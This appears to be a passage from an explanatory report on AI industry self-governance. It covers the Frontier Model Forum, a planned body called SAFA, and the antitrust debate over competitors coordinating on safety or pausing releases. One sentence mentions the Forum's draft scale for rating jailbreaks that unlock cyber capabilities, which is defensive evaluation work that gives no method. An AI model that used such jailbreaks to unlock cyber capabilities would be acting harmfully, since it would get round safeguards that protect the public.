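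Someone who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that creating such organisations may not solve the problems of governing AI, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry. The Forum's own history makes this warning hard to dismiss, even from an anonymous source. Its founders announced it five days after the White House commitments, took years to keep some of their promises for it, and never kept others. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. Nick Clegg, who had spoken for Meta when it joined the Forum, also criticised industry self-policing that month.

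### The antitrust dispute

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and its effect on joint safety work depends on what the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if three companies adopt the same incident-reporting form. But if the companies agree not to release stronger models for six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, and none of the three has to worry that the others will overtake it. According to a legal analysis published by Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety step available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

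In his September essay, Amodei said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier call by Anthropic for regulators to issue guidance on permissible safety coordination in the industry.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, reporting that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building defences against competitors. Whether the request was narrow or broad depends partly on what one counts, because a waiver covering only a few conversations could lead to an agreement that affects every customer.

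Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, replied on 15 September at a Georgetown University event. He did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion. He said that companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of them. He reasoned that regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that if the established companies can also coordinate, they face less competition from each other as well.

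Ferguson's objection is strongest against a joint slowdown by the leading companies. It is weaker against common rules for incident reports, which a small developer could follow at modest cost. Its force against accreditation is somewhere in between. If SAFA approved only a few expensive auditors and customers began to insist on them, small competitors would suffer even though the same rules applied to everyone.

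The prospective partners disagreed on whether they needed a waiver. Lehane said he saw no need for one if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only wanted to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts took a similar view, citing a past statement by US authorities that antitrust law allows companies to share cybersecurity information, The Indian Express reports. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also writes that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

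Another article in Lawfare suggests that the FTC and the Justice Department could act without Congress by reinstating and updating their guidance, and making clear that they would judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treating it as illegal "per se", regardless of its benefits. Such guidance would help with SAFA's testing standards and incident reports, but it would help less with agreements between companies to delay their products.

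Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, opposed any waiver. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to a few companies with the same commercial interests writing them. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome too. But his complaint matches later news reports that three large developers were planning SAFA and had not settled how anyone else could join.

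Antitrust law applies to agreements between competitors whichever organisation hosts the meeting, so moving the work out of the Forum would not solve the legal problem. Chris Meserole had already asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what the Forum's members may share, and SAFA's founders would need the same guidance.

### The Forum's joint work in late 2026

The Forum kept working on common methods while three of its members planned SAFA. In late 2026, the Forum published its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyber capabilities.

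SAFA could use methods like this without replacing the Forum. The Forum's members could continue to exchange confidential warnings and draft tests, while SAFA set requirements and accredited the people who check compliance. The three companies would then pay for both organisations. They may have to decide soon whether to do so, because any three-year funding commitments the founders made in 2023 would end in 2026, shortly before or around SAFA's planned launch.
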